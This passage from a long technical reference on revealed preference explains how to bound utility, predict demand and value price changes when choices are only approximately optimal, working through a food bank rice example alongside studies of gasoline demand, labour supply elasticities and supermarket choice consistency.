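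A ranking alone can't provide such limits. Varian used a linear program to check whether every utility function that fits consistent data ranks one bundle above another. Lanier and colleagues contrast this with bounds in money, which the food bank can compare with its costs. If the extra rice costs $7 to supply, the shopper values it at more than that. If it costs $14, the shopper values it at less, and if it costs $10, the purchases aren't enough to determine whether the rice is worth its cost.

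An official can also add money values across people. Suppose the 6 kilograms would come from another household, which would lose at most $7 by giving them up. The shopper gains at least $8, so the shopper could pay the household $7.50 and both would be better off. The Kaldor criterion tests whether the winners could compensate the losers in this way. Chambers and Echenique study when demand data can show that a policy fails this test. A policy can pass even if nobody pays the compensation, and a household with little money may be able to offer only a few dollars for rice it badly needs.

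### Options the shopper never chose

The food bank may only have 8-kilogram sacks, a quantity the shopper never bought, but we can still find an upper bound on *u*(8) − *u*(4). At $2 a kilogram, the shopper declined 4 more kilograms that would have cost $8, so those 4 kilograms are worth at most $9. The four longer chains all give looser bounds, the lowest of which is $12.

The purchases put no lower bound on the utility of 8 kilograms of rice relative to 4. Each purchase only limits how good the rejected options can be relative to the chosen one, and the shopper never chose 8 kilograms. Even if 8 kilograms would make the shopper a million dollars worse off than 4, the shopper would still have bought 10, 4 and 6 kilograms.

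Allen and Rehbeck prove that this holds for any option absent from the data. If *x¹* is absent, the difference has no lower bound, and if *x⁰* is absent, it has no upper bound. A purchase close to the absent option doesn't provide the missing bound. If the shopper had bought 9.99 kilograms instead of 10, *u*(10) − *u*(4) would have no lower bound.

Most people would reject the million-dollar loss because they assume things about rice that the definition leaves out. One is monotonicity, meaning that more is never worse. Under this assumption, 8 kilograms is at least as good as 6. The purchases imply that 6 kilograms is worth exactly $5 more than 4 when ε is $1, so the lower bound becomes $5. This bound is sharp because the seventh and eighth kilograms could be worth nothing and the ninth and tenth worth $3 together.

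That pattern would be odd for someone eating rice at home. Concavity rules it out by requiring each extra kilogram to be worth no more than the one before. Because 8 is halfway between 6 and 10, concavity makes *u*(8) at least the average of *u*(6) and *u*(10). Since *u*(6) exceeds *u*(4) by at least $5 and *u*(10) exceeds it by at least $8, *u*(8) exceeds it by at least $6.50. For the function with the 75-cent kilograms, the difference is exactly $6.50.

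| Assumptions about utility | Lower bound on *u*(8) − *u*(4) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $9 |
| More is never worse | $5 | $9 |
| More is never worse, and utility is concave | $6.50 | $9 |

For 8 kilograms, concavity alone would also have given $6.50, because the shopper bought both smaller and larger quantities. Concavity alone gives no lower bound for 12 kilograms, more than the shopper ever bought, because a concave function can rise until 10 kilograms and then fall arbitrarily steeply. Monotonicity rules out that fall, so 12 kilograms is worth at least as much as 10, and between $8 and $16 more than 4 kilograms.

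The value of the first few kilograms has no upper bound, even with both assumptions. Lanier and colleagues show this with a consumer who buys one unit of a good for $1. An increasing, concave utility function fits this purchase whether the unit is worth $1, $100 or any larger amount to the consumer. Similarly, the rice shopper's first 4 kilograms are worth at least $12, but could be worth much more if the shopper would otherwise go hungry. To find out, the analyst would have to observe purchases at prices high enough to make the shopper give up most of the rice.

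Lanier and colleagues also give a linear program for bounding the utility of unchosen options when utility is increasing and concave. It treats each unchosen option as an additional purchase, made without error at unknown prices, and solves for those prices along with the utilities. Their admissible set contains the functions that minimise the total error across the purchases, rather than those that keep every error below a cap. For the rice shopper, 10 kilograms is then worth between $8 and $14 more than 4, and 8 kilograms is worth between $6 and $10 more than 4. Both ranges are wider than under the $1 cap, because minimising the total error doesn't fix the value of the fifth and sixth kilograms.

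### What the added assumptions cost

The analyst can assume that the utility function is increasing and concave without raising ε*, because whenever any utility function ε-rationalises the data, an increasing and concave one does too. A good fit is therefore not evidence for either assumption.

The purchases can't test concavity. A shopper might, for example, get nothing from the seventh and eighth kilograms of rice but value the ninth and tenth. If rice has a fixed price per kilogram, buying 8 is never this shopper's best choice, since 6 would be cheaper and just as good. Their best purchases therefore skip the quantities that would distinguish them from someone with a concave utility function.

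In an example from Lanier and colleagues, assuming concavity halves the upper bound on a utility difference without any new data. A consumer buys one unit of a good on one occasion and three on another, both times at $1 a unit. If the choices are exact, the second and third units are together worth exactly $2. Without concavity, the third unit could be worth almost all of that. Concavity means it can't be worth more than the second, so it is worth at most $1.

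Whether it is reasonable to assume diminishing marginal utility depends on the good. A cook whose recipe needs three eggs may have little use for a second egg without the third, and half a course of antibiotics may be worth much less than half of a full course. Monotonicity is usually a safer assumption, because people can often store or give away what they don't want. It would still be wrong for a dose of medicine, or for food that a household has to pay to throw away.

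Other kinds of choice can provide a test, such as whether the shopper ever buys an 8-kilogram sack when a shop sells them at a discount. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives a general test of whether choices from budget sets, which need not be linear, fit an increasing and quasi-concave utility function. It requires no more checks than there are observations. Quasi-concave means that a blend of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, which is a weaker condition than concavity. When rice is the only good, any increasing function is quasi-concave, including one that gives no value to the seventh and eighth kilograms.

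For options the shopper did choose, the assumptions often matter less. The bounds of $8 and $13 for 10 kilograms against 4 don't change, because the functions that reach them are increasing and concave. Allen and Rehbeck note that concavity can tighten such bounds in other datasets when ε is positive, but not when choices are exact.

### Bounds on the value of gasoline

Allen and Rehbeck applied these bounds to gasoline, using the 2001 US National Household Travel Survey. The survey gives each household's annual consumption, estimated from odometer readings and fuel efficiency, and the average price in its county. Because each household appears only once, Allen and Rehbeck first estimated a smooth demand curve for a representative consumer with average income. Even the smoothed demand sometimes rose with price, so it didn't fit quasilinear utility exactly.

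They then compared 101 quantities on the estimated curve with the median quantity. They chose only quantities that the curve assigned to a price in the data, because any other quantity would have had at least one infinite bound. Smoothing the data more or less heavily changed predicted demand noticeably, but the bounds on utility were relatively narrow either way.

The upper bounds rose steadily with quantity, as they must under the chain formula when the comparison quantity stays fixed. The lower bound, however, was sometimes lower for a larger quantity of gasoline than for a smaller one. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that a larger quantity is worth at least as much as a smaller one, would remove these dips.

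These results have a weakness that the rice example avoids. They rely on estimated quantities for an average consumer, and a bound can change from finite to infinite when a quantity moves slightly away from the one in the data. Allen and Rehbeck prove that their bounds for price changes approach the correct values as the estimates improve. For utility differences, they can prove this only if the analyst knows one of the quantities exactly.

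## Deciding how much error to allow

The range of $8 to $13 for the food bank's rice assumes that the shopper never fell short of the best choice by more than $1. That $1 is ε*, the smallest error that reconciles the purchases, but the purchases don't rule out larger mistakes. If the shopper made larger ones, the true value of the rice may lie outside the range.

Allen and Rehbeck focus on ε* because it produces the tightest bounds the data permit. But an analyst who wants bounds that are sure to contain the true value needs an ε at least as large as the shopper's worst mistake.

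### Why the smallest error is often too small

Suppose the shopper really values each of the first 6 kilograms of rice at $3, each of the next 4 at $1, and any more at nothing. Then buying 10 kilograms at $1 a kilogram and 6 at $3 was as good as any alternative. The only mistake was buying 4 kilograms at $2 instead of 6, which left the shopper $2 worse off.

An analyst who sees only the records doesn't know this. The table shows what the analyst concludes from three versions of the data. Each version includes the first two purchases, and the shopper made no mistake in any third purchase.

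| Third purchase | ε* | Inferred value of the fifth and sixth kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | At most $4 |
| 6 kg at $2.10 | $0.10 | Exactly $4.10 |
| 6 kg at $3 | $1 | Exactly $5 |

The true value is $6 and the true mistake is $2 in every row, so all three conclusions are wrong, including the two stated to the cent. With two purchases, nothing contradicts the mistake, so the analyst concludes that the shopper makes no errors. A third purchase at $2.10 contradicts it, but the prices are so close that an error of 10 cents can explain the conflict.

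The cycles show why ε* tends to be low. The money wasted around any cycle is at most the sum of the shopper's true mistakes on those purchases, so the average waste is at most the average mistake. When ε* is positive, it equals the average waste on the worst cycle, so it can equal the shopper's largest mistake only if the shopper made a mistake of that size on every purchase in that cycle. In the last row, the shopper was off by $2 on one purchase and by nothing on the other, and ε* is the average, $1.

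### Exact answers from inconsistent choices

The three original purchases put *u*(6) − *u*(4) between 6 − ε and 4 + ε, so the bounds meet at $5 when ε is $1. If ε is $3, the difference could be anything from $3 to $7.

Bounds meet in this way in any dataset with a positive ε*. Added together, the inequalities around the worst cycle of *M* purchases require the total waste to be at most *Mε*, and at ε* the total waste equals this limit. If any of the inequalities were strict, the total waste would be less than *Mε**. So every inequality on the cycle holds with equality, which fixes the utility difference between any two bundles on it at a single number.

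This means the most contradictory choices in a dataset get the most precise values. Suppose a second shopper bought 4 kilograms at $3 and 6 kilograms at $2, which is consistent. With no error allowed, those purchases put the value of the extra 2 kilograms between $4 and $6. With the same $1 allowance as the first shopper, the range is $3 to $7, so the analyst gets a less precise value for this consistent shopper than for the first, who bought more rice at the higher price.

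The answer is exact because $1 is the smallest allowance that fits the first shopper's purchases, and it leaves only one possible value. Allen and Rehbeck also used the smallest error for their gasoline bounds, which were narrow. Those widths show the least uncertainty the data could leave, so a reader who suspects larger mistakes should expect wider bounds.

### How much error a conclusion can withstand

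An analyst who can't defend a single value of ε can vary it and see which conclusions hold. The last column of this table gives, for each comparison, the value of ε at which the lower bound reaches zero. At that value, some admissible utility function no longer ranks the larger quantity higher.

| Comparison | Range at ε = $1 | Range at ε = $3 | Ranking fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg over 4 kg | $5 | $3 to $7 | $6 |
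| 10 kg over 4 kg | $8 to $13 | $4 to $15 | $6 |
| 10 kg over 6 kg | $3 to $8 | $1 to $12 | $4 |

In the second row, the lower bound falls by $2 for every extra dollar of error until ε reaches $4, and by $1 after that. Each link in a chain adds one ε, and the best chain at first has two links because it runs through the purchase of 6 kilograms. Above $4, the direct comparison, which has only one link, gives a tighter bound. Conclusions that depend on long chains are therefore the most sensitive to the choice of ε.

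Allen and Rehbeck suggest finding the largest error at which a limit on predicted demand still holds, and an analyst can do the same for utility. To find the smallest error at which a ranking of two purchased bundles could be false, the analyst minimises ε as before but adds the constraint that *u(x¹) − u(x⁰)* is at most zero. This is still a linear program, so it takes no more work than finding ε*.

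For a budget decision, the relevant threshold is the cost rather than zero. The food bank's manager had concluded that 6 more kilograms were worth supplying at $7, because the lower bound was $8. That conclusion fails once ε reaches $1.50, and the conclusion that the rice isn't worth supplying at $14 fails at $2. The ranking of 10 kilograms over 4 holds until ε reaches $6, but the manager already believed that more rice was better. The conclusions that could change the decision fail at much smaller values of ε.

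Analysts should report these values beside the bounds so that readers can judge whether a mistake of that size is likely without accepting the analyst's choice of ε. For someone buying a familiar food, a $1.50 mistake is plausible, but a $6 mistake is hard to believe because it would be three quarters of the shopper's $8 bill at the second purchase.

### A limit from outside the data

An analyst can choose ε by asking how large a loss people would plausibly tolerate, instead of taking it from the purchases. Chetty took this approach in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (working paper 2009, journal article 2012), which studied the effect of taxes on work. The effect was measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when take-home pay changes by 1%. Studies disagreed widely about its size, and Chetty asked whether people's slowness to adjust could explain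 the disagreement.

Chetty assumed that people's choices cost them, on average, no more than a share *δ* of the money at stake. Even a small *δ* allows large deviations from the best choice, because a deviation a tenth as large costs only a hundredth as much. If *e* is the true elasticity, average behaviour can differ from the best by a proportion of about √(2*eδ*). With an elasticity of 1 and a loss of 1%, that is 14%.

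People might be too high before a price change and too low after it, or the reverse. The observed elasticity *ê* can therefore differ from the true one by twice that amount, divided by the proportional price change *d*:

*|ê − e| ≤ 2√(2eδ) / d*.

Suppose a study measures an elasticity of 0.2 and *δ* is 1%. The true elasticity could be above 2 if the price changed by 20%, but at most 0.85 if the price changed by 40%. As in the rice example, large price changes are more informative because people lose more by ignoring them.

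Chetty considered a 1% loss a plausible benchmark. For example, he calculated that with an elasticity of 0.5, a worker who earned $100,000 before the US tax reform of 1986 should have responded by earning another $13,000 before tax. After allowing for the extra effort, the worker would have been only $1,000 a year better off, and the trouble of finding the extra work could easily have outweighed that gain.

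Chetty then combined fifteen estimates from studies of hours and taxable income.

| Average loss allowed, as a share of net earnings | Elasticities that fit all fifteen estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (the minimum) | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.15 to 1.23 |

The first row is the counterpart of ε*, and it has the same false precision. Chetty nevertheless preferred 0.33 as a point estimate, arguing that if one observed every elasticity that losses of a given size could produce, the smallest loss that reconciled them would be the true one. But fifteen studies may not include the extreme cases. When Chetty added studies of top earners and comparisons across countries and wage levels, the range at 1% became 0.47 to 0.51, which excludes 0.33. Chetty had good reasons to leave those studies out, since top earners may have changed what they reported to the tax office more than how much they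 worked. Still, the choice of studies changed the estimate by more than the width of the range.

An outside limit can also conflict with the data. For the households in the Stanford supermarket records, 1% of the average four-week food bill is about $2, but even the lowest ε* was $5.73. The two aren't directly comparable, because Chetty's limit applies to the average loss and ε* to the largest. But an analyst who believed no household ever lost more than $2 in a period would have to conclude that something other than poor choices explains most of the misfit.

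The right limit also depends on the length of a period. Chetty points out that if the loss comes from a fixed cost of changing behaviour, the percentage limit should be twelve times as large for monthly data as for annual data. For the households, 1% of a year's food spending is about $28, close to the median ε* of $28.59. A 1% limit can therefore look far too strict or about right, depending on whether people incur the loss every period or once a year.

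### Comparison with random choice

Analysts can also judge ε* by comparing it with the value they would get from someone who ignored prices. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a benchmark of this kind for tests such as GARP. The analyst keeps the prices and budgets but replaces each purchase with a random one that uses up the budget. If random purchases often pass the test, passing it is weak evidence that the shopper is maximizing utility.

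The rice shopper has no fixed budget, so it is simpler to shuffle the three quantities among the three prices. There are six possible orders.

| Kilograms bought at $1, $2 and $3 | ε* |
|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4 | $0 |
| 10, 4, 6 (the real purchases) | $1 |
| 6, 10, 4 | $2 |
| 4, 10, 6 | $3 |
| 6, 4, 10 | $4 |
| 4, 6, 10 | $6 |

Two of the six orders have an ε* of $1 or less. A shopper who bought these quantities in a random order would get an ε* that low a third of the time, so an ε* of $1 is weak evidence that the shopper paid attention to prices. Even perfect consistency would happen by chance one time in six. With four purchases there are 24 orders, and perfect consistency would happen by chance less than one time in 20.

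In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues turned shuffling into a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that a consumer chooses at random, and they reject it only if the data give enough evidence of approximate utility maximisation. Most earlier work instead presumed utility maximisation and required evidence to reject it.

These benchmarks show how much an assumed error rules out, not how large the shopper's mistakes were. At ε = $3, four of the six orders would fit, so the model excludes little that random behaviour would produce. The bounds at $3 are still valid if the mistakes never exceeded $3, but the fit is no evidence that the shopper was maximising anything.

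### Borrowing an error level from another setting

An analyst could measure a person's errors once, in a short experiment, and use the result to set ε for their other choices, but only if people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China.

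Each customer made 22 choices in an experiment, dividing 100 tokens between two accounts. The accounts converted tokens into cash at different rates, and only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers also had 24 months of the same customers' purchases of meat and vegetables. They scored both sets of choices on four measures of consistency:

- the critical cost efficiency index, which is one minus the Afriat index of how far budgets must shrink;
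- the Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another;
- the money pump index, the average share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting a contradiction;
- the minimum cost index, the cost of the cheapest set of comparisons that one would have to discard to make the rest consistent.

The average efficiency scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people's scores in one setting were almost unrelated to their scores in the other. The rank correlations for the four measures ranged from −0.011 to 0.050, where zero means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. When the researchers scored the supermarket purchases against quasilinear utility, the model behind ε*, the correlation with efficiency in the experiment was −0.060.

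Even the matching averages are misleading, because random choices would have scored about 0.64 in the experiment and 0.85 in the supermarket. A score of 0.94 was therefore much further above chance in the experiment. At the usual 5% level, a shuffling test like the one Cherchye and colleagues proposed classified 77% of the customers as approximate maximisers in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

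The correlations may be near zero because the scores are too noisy to reveal a relationship between consistency in different settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared consistency scores for customers' meat and vegetable purchases in different pairs of years, and the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19. A score that barely predicts the same person's later supermarket score is unlikely to predict much about their choices elsewhere. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, the correlations between three similar tasks were higher, from 0.25 to 0.41. One of these tasks involved choosing between ham and tomatoes, so what people chose between mattered less than whether they chose on an experimenter's screen.

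Practice seems to explain some of the difference. Efficiency in the experiment rose from 0.967 in the first 11 choices to 0.981 in the last 11. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, but not detectably so in the experiment. An error level measured on an unfamiliar task may therefore reflect how quickly someone learns that task, which has little to do with how they choose in the supermarket.

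People's circumstances may also affect how efficiently they choose. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, compared the purchases of 1,664 Danish households with their answers to questions about stress, self-control and money. Households that reported more stress or more financial worry chose slightly more efficiently, with an efficiency score 0.017 higher for each one-point rise on either scale, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay more attention to prices. The study was observational, so the worry may not be the cause, and earlier research found that easing financial worries made factory workers more productive.

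A much larger difference came from how the researchers grouped the purchases. The Danish households had an average efficiency of 0.51, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 in two earlier studies of supermarket records. The earlier studies combined purchases into 24 or 26 monthly observations per household, whereas Crawford and Pless used an average of 129 daily ones. They think the difference in grouping explains most of the gap, because additional observations can expose more contradictions.

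Crawford and Pless describe the result as households wasting almost half of their day-to-day budgets. That reading is too strong, because the index, like ε*, depends on the worst contradictions, not the typical purchase. In addition, about 98% of the prices were missing, since the records give a product's price only on days when the household bought it. They filled the gaps with prices drawn at random from those observed for the same product, and a wrong price can make a sensible purchase look like a mistake.

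An analyst who applied an error level from relaxed households to worried ones would probably be off by a few hundredths of the budget, but could be off by almost half the budget when applying a level from monthly records to daily ones.

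## Predicting choices and welfare at new prices

A food bank that hands out rice decides how much the shopper gets, but a tax or subsidy changes only the price and leaves the quantity up to the shopper. An official who wants to know how much money a $1 tax on rice would raise, or how much worse off it would leave the shopper, has to predict how much rice the shopper would buy at the new price, a choice nobody has observed.

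A shopper who settles for good enough may not buy the best quantity at the new price, so the prediction would be uncertain even if the analyst knew the shopper's utility function exactly. Allen and Rehbeck call this added uncertainty the prediction wedge, to distinguish it from the measurement wedge, which is the uncertainty about the utility function. The largest shortfall the analyst allows is *ε_M* in the recorded purchases and *ε_P* at the new price.

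The data imply that *ε_M* is at least ε*, but they put no upper limit on *ε_P*. Without a limit, the shopper could buy any amount at the new price, so the analyst could predict nothing. Allen and Rehbeck therefore assume that the error at new prices is no larger than the error in the data, and set both to ε*. The exact method makes the same assumption with both errors set to zero.

### When the equal-error assumption is doubtful

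The rice purchases show how the assumption can fail. Suppose the analyst had seen only the first two, 10 kilograms at $1 and 4 kilograms at $2. They fit exactly, so ε* was zero and the analyst would have predicted at most 4 kilograms at $3. The shopper then bought 6, which raised ε* to $1. By construction, the method predicts exactly the purchases that would leave ε* unchanged, so it rules out any purchase that would raise ε*.

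A new purchase should rarely raise ε* if the new occasion is like the old ones. Suppose an analyst has 26 purchases and wants to predict the 27th, and any of the 27 was equally likely to come last. The last purchase can raise ε* only if it belongs to the worst cycle among all 27. If that cycle is a pair, the chance is at most 2 in 27, or about 7%.

A new policy usually breaks that condition because it sets a price outside the shopper's experience. Allen and Rehbeck accept that one can question their assumption when the new setting differs significantly from the data. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because supermarket customers' consistency in an experiment was almost unrelated to their consistency in the shop. The error could also shrink, for example if a large, well-publicised tax makes people more attentive to prices. An analyst who doubts the assumption can choose a different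 *ε_P* and see how the prediction changes.

### How much rice at $2.50?

Let *p̃* be the new price and *x̃* the quantity the shopper will buy. The recorded purchase *xʳ* came within *ε_M* of the best available at *pʳ*, so

*u(x̃) − u(xʳ) ≤ pʳ·(x̃ − xʳ) + ε_M*.

The new purchase will come within *ε_P* of the best available at *p̃*, so

*u(xʳ) − u(x̃) ≤ p̃·(xʳ − x̃) + ε_P*.

Adding the two removes the unknown utilities. If both errors equal ε, the result is

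*(p̃ − pʳ)·(x̃ − xʳ) ≤ 2ε*.

This is the approximate law of demand with one of the two purchases unknown. For a price of $2.50 and an ε of $1, the three recorded purchases give three limits on the unknown purchase.

| Recorded purchase | Inequality | Prediction at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg at $1 | 1.50 × (*x̃* − 10) ≤ 2 | At most 11.3 kg |
| 4 kg at $2 | 0.50 × (*x̃* − 4) ≤ 2 | At most 8 kg |
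| 6 kg at $3 | −0.50 × (*x̃* − 6) ≤ 2 | At least 2 kg |

The shopper will buy between 2 and 8 kilograms. Chains through several purchases can narrow this kind of range in other datasets, but here they don't. If a $1 tax raised the price to $2.50, this shopper would pay between $2 and $8 in tax.

Most of that range comes from the prediction wedge. If the shopper were sure to choose perfectly at $2.50, so that *ε_P* was zero, the prediction would be 4 to 6 kilograms. Each dollar of *ε_P* widens the range by 2 kilograms at each end. If the shopper's error doubled to $2 at the new price, the range would be 0 to 10 kilograms.

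The prediction also depends on whether the analyst totals or averages the errors. The smallest possible total error for the rice purchases is $2. If the new purchase must not raise that total, it must be perfect under some utility function that achieves it, and the prediction is again 4 to 6 kilograms. Allen and Rehbeck suggest that this may suit a shopper who chose perfectly but whose purchases were recorded inaccurately. If the new purchase must instead not raise the average error, it can be off by up to 67 cents, and the prediction is about 2.7 to 7.3 kilograms.

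### Why the prediction is loose

With an ε of $1, the purchases imply that 6 kilograms are worth exactly $5 more than 4, or $2.50 a kilogram. At a price of $2.50, the shopper would do equally well with either quantity, so this exact value does little to predict the choice. A tolerance for small losses further widens the range of quantities the shopper might buy, since buying slightly too much or too little loses the shopper almost nothing.

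In a utility bound, the analyst adds ε dollars for each link in the chain. To predict a quantity, the analyst converts dollars into kilograms by dividing 2ε by the difference between the two prices. If 2ε is $2 and the prices differ by 50 cents per kilogram, the error can be as large as 4 kilograms. A smaller price difference allows a larger error.

A purchase at almost the same price is therefore nearly useless for predicting the quantity, although it is very useful in the exact method. The predictions for a range of prices show this.

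| New price per kg | Predicted quantity at ε = $1 |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | At least 5 kg |
| $1.50 | 4.7 to 14 kg |
| $2.00 | 4 to 12 kg |
| $2.50 | 2 to 8 kg |
| $3.00 | 0 to 6 kg |
| $4.00 | 0 to 5 kg |

The shopper bought 4 kilograms at $2 but could buy three times as much at the same price next time. Both limits fall as the price rises, even though the shopper bought more at $3 than at $2. Allen and Rehbeck prove that the limits always do so when there is only one good.

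More records would help only up to a point. The earlier shopper's purchases lie on a straight demand line from 4 kilograms at $3 to 10 kilograms at $1, so the shopper buys 7 kilograms at $2. With a $1 allowance, the most informative purchases for predicting demand at $2 are those made at prices about 82 cents above and below it. Purchases at closer prices leave too much room for error, and those at more distant prices reflect a different demand. Even with a record of every purchase on the line, the analyst can only predict that the shopper will buy between 2.1 and 11.9 kilograms at $2. With a 6-cent allowance, the range would be 5.8 to 8.2 kilograms.

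### Prices outside the observed range

The first row of the table has no upper limit because the analyst needs a purchase at a lower price to cap the quantity at a new price, and the shopper never faced a price below $1. Under the utility function built earlier from the shortest routes, every kilogram of rice after the eleventh is worth exactly $1, so at a price of $1 the shopper would be equally well off buying eleven kilograms or any larger amount.

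With several goods, the predicted quantities have an upper limit only if some weighted average of the observed prices is below the new price of every good. The shopper at the start of this reference faced prices of $2 for rice and $1 for lentils in one week, and the reverse in the other. Averaging the two weeks gives $1.50 for each. The predicted quantities therefore have an upper limit if both foods cost $1.60, but not if both cost $1.40, even though each food cost only $1 in one of the weeks.

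The lower limit, by contrast, needs a purchase at a higher price. If a tax raises the price of rice above every observed price, the analyst can't rule out that the shopper will stop buying it.

An official therefore can't use these records to put an upper limit on the cost of a subsidy that would take the price below $1. One remedy is to assume a limit on spending. If the shopper never spends more than $18 on rice, their largest bill so far, they will buy at most 20 kilograms at 90 cents. Such limits are easy to add to the linear program, but if they conflict with the data, no prediction is possible. The general model of utility maximisation needs them far more often. Without an assumption about spending, it allows any quantity of any single good at new prices, from zero upwards, even when past choices were perfect.

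### What a price change costs the shopper

To value a price change, economists use indirect utility, the most a person could gain at given prices:

*V(p) = the largest value of u(x) − p·x over all bundles x*.

Under the same utility function, the shopper's indirect utility *V(p)* at a price of $1 is $16, but the actual purchase gave only $15. Allen and Rehbeck use "approximate indirect utility" for the amount the shopper actually gets, which is at most ε below *V(p)*.

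The analyst doesn't know *V*, but can bound its changes because the shopper could always have bought the same bundle at a different price. If the shopper bought *xʳ* at *pʳ*, then for any other price *p*,

*V(pʳ) − V(p) ≤ xʳ·(p − pʳ) + ε*.

A price rise therefore costs the shopper at most the extra money needed to keep buying the old bundle, plus the allowance for error.

Suppose a tax would raise the price of rice from $1.50 to $2.50, two prices the shopper has never faced. The analyst can find the largest possible loss in two parts:

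- At $1, the shopper bought 10 kilograms, which would have cost $10 more at $2. A rise from $1 to $2 therefore costs the shopper at most $11. The second half of the rise hurts no more than the first, because a shopper who chooses well buys no more rice as the price goes up. So the rise from $1.50 to $2 costs at most $5.50.
- At $2, the shopper bought 4 kilograms, which would have cost $2 more at $2.50. The rise from $2 to $2.50 therefore costs at most $3.

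Together these make $8.50.

The smallest loss can be calculated from the 6 kilograms that the shopper bought at $3. They would have cost $9 less at $1.50, so a rise from $1.50 to $3 costs the shopper at least $8. By the same halving argument, the last 50 cents of the rise accounts for at most $2.50 of that loss, so the rise from $1.50 to $2.50 costs at least $5.50.

The limits of $5.50 and $8.50 assume that the shopper chooses perfectly at both prices. The prediction wedge widens the range by $1 at each end, since the shopper might choose perfectly before the tax and lose $1 through a poor choice after it, or the reverse. The tax therefore costs the shopper between $4.50 and $9.50.

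When a price change is small, allowing for mistakes can affect the predicted gain or loss more than the price change does. If the price fell from $2 to $1.90, a shopper who always chose perfectly would gain between 60 cents and $1.10. If the shopper could make an error of up to $1 at each price, the range would run from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of $2.10. Even with no price change, the shopper could end up as much as $1 better or worse off.

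Those changes arguably aren't due to the policy. If the shopper falls short by the same amount before and after the price cut, the errors cancel and the narrower range is correct. The wider range describes how well off the shopper will actually be. An official should explain what a reported range measures, because here only the narrower one shows that the price cut helps.

In larger datasets, a linear program computes the bounds. It adds two purchases to the data, one at the old prices and one at the new, with unknown quantities and utilities, and allows each an error of ε. Even if the data already include one of those prices, the program treats the quantity as unknown, because the shopper may choose differently next time. With one good and no error, the largest gain from a price fall is the area under the highest demand curve that fits the data, so the method gives the usual measure of consumer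 surplus.

### Why unobserved prices are easier than unobserved bundles

A quantity the shopper never chose, such as 8 kilograms of rice, has no lower bound on its utility, because it might be very bad and the shopper might have avoided it for that reason. The best choice at a new price does have a lower bound, because the shopper could still buy one of the old bundles whatever the price, and the best choice is at least as good as that bundle.

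The halving argument also works without assumptions about the shopper's tastes. For any fixed bundle, *u(x) − p·x* is a straight line in the price. Indirect utility is the highest of these lines at each price, so it has the convex shape the argument requires even if the shopper's utility function is neither increasing nor concave. The analyst can therefore interpolate between observed prices, but would have to assume concavity to interpolate between observed quantities.

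If the price falls below both its current level and every observed price, the possible gain has no upper bound, because the shopper might want an enormous amount at that price. At exactly $1, the edge of the observed range, the analyst can't cap how much rice the shopper will buy but can still cap the welfare gain. A fall from $2.50 to $1 is worth at most $15 to the shopper.

### Gasoline demand and the price at the pump

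Allen and Rehbeck also computed quantity and welfare bounds from the 2001 US travel survey they had used to value gasoline. The sample comes from *Measuring the price responsiveness of gasoline demand* (Blundell, Horowitz and Parey, 2012) and contains 5,254 households, each with at least two adults and a child under 16. A typical household bought about 1,300 gallons a year. The middle 90% of prices ran only from $1.215 to $1.436 a gallon.

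Allen and Rehbeck smoothed the demand curve by averaging the consumption of households with similar prices and incomes, after adjusting for other characteristics. They tried bandwidths of three quarters of a standard deviation and one standard deviation, or roughly 6 and 8 cents for the price. The bandwidth set how much a household's price and income could differ before it was left out of the average. They then valued a change from the mean price of $1.334 to each other price.

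The welfare bounds were relatively narrow at both bandwidths, but the width of the quantity bounds depended noticeably on the bandwidth.

The small differences between prices probably explain the contrast. If ε were $5 a year, a $5 error at each of two prices 10 cents apart could put predicted consumption off by 100 gallons. But a 10-cent price rise costs a household that buys 1,300 gallons about $130, and the same errors change that by only $10. Any change in ε* from the smoothing therefore affects the quantity bounds much more than the welfare bounds.

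Economists often want to know the deadweight loss from a gasoline tax, which is the part of the loss to consumers that the government doesn't collect as revenue. This can be uncertain even when the welfare bounds are narrow, because revenue depends on the quantity sold, which is still uncertain. Blundell and colleagues estimated the deadweight loss for a tax that raised the price from $1.215 to $1.436. For middle-income households, it was 6.1% of the tax paid when they used the smoothed demand curve unchanged, and 9.2% when they forced the curve to obey consumer theory.

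Blundell and colleagues constrained the curve because parts of it sloped upwards, which they attributed to sampling error rather than behaviour. If they are right, the ε* for gasoline partly reflects noise in the estimates, and setting *ε_P* equal to it allows for mistakes that drivers may never make. They also found that middle-income households responded more to prices than richer or poorer ones. Bounds for a single average consumer can't show this difference.

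Allen and Rehbeck present the gasoline results as an illustration of the method. Their paper was still a working paper in June 2026 (Rehbeck, 2026), although the companion paper on satisficing was forthcoming in *Quantitative Economics*.

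## Ranking options when utility has no money scale

All the dollar bounds so far depend on quasilinear utility, which rules out income effects. When an analyst has to allow for income effects, as in a study of housing, the utility function only ranks bundles.

Without a money scale, assuming that a shopper's errors are "at most ε" does not restrict their choices. The analyst can replace any utility function with one that ranks every bundle the same way but whose values all lie between 0 and ε, so that every purchase comes within ε of the best available. The analyst must therefore measure mistakes in some other unit, such as a share of the budget or a quantity of food, and the choice of unit can change which bundle the shopper seems to prefer.

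### What counts as the mistake

Suppose a shopper buys rice and lentils in two weeks, with $12 to spend each time.

| | Rice, per kg | Lentils, per kg | Bundle bought | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | (5, 2) | $10.50 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | (3, 4.5) | $9 |

Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's bundle and had money left over, so no increasing utility function fits both choices. Chen and colleagues compare five measures of how far such data are from consistency:

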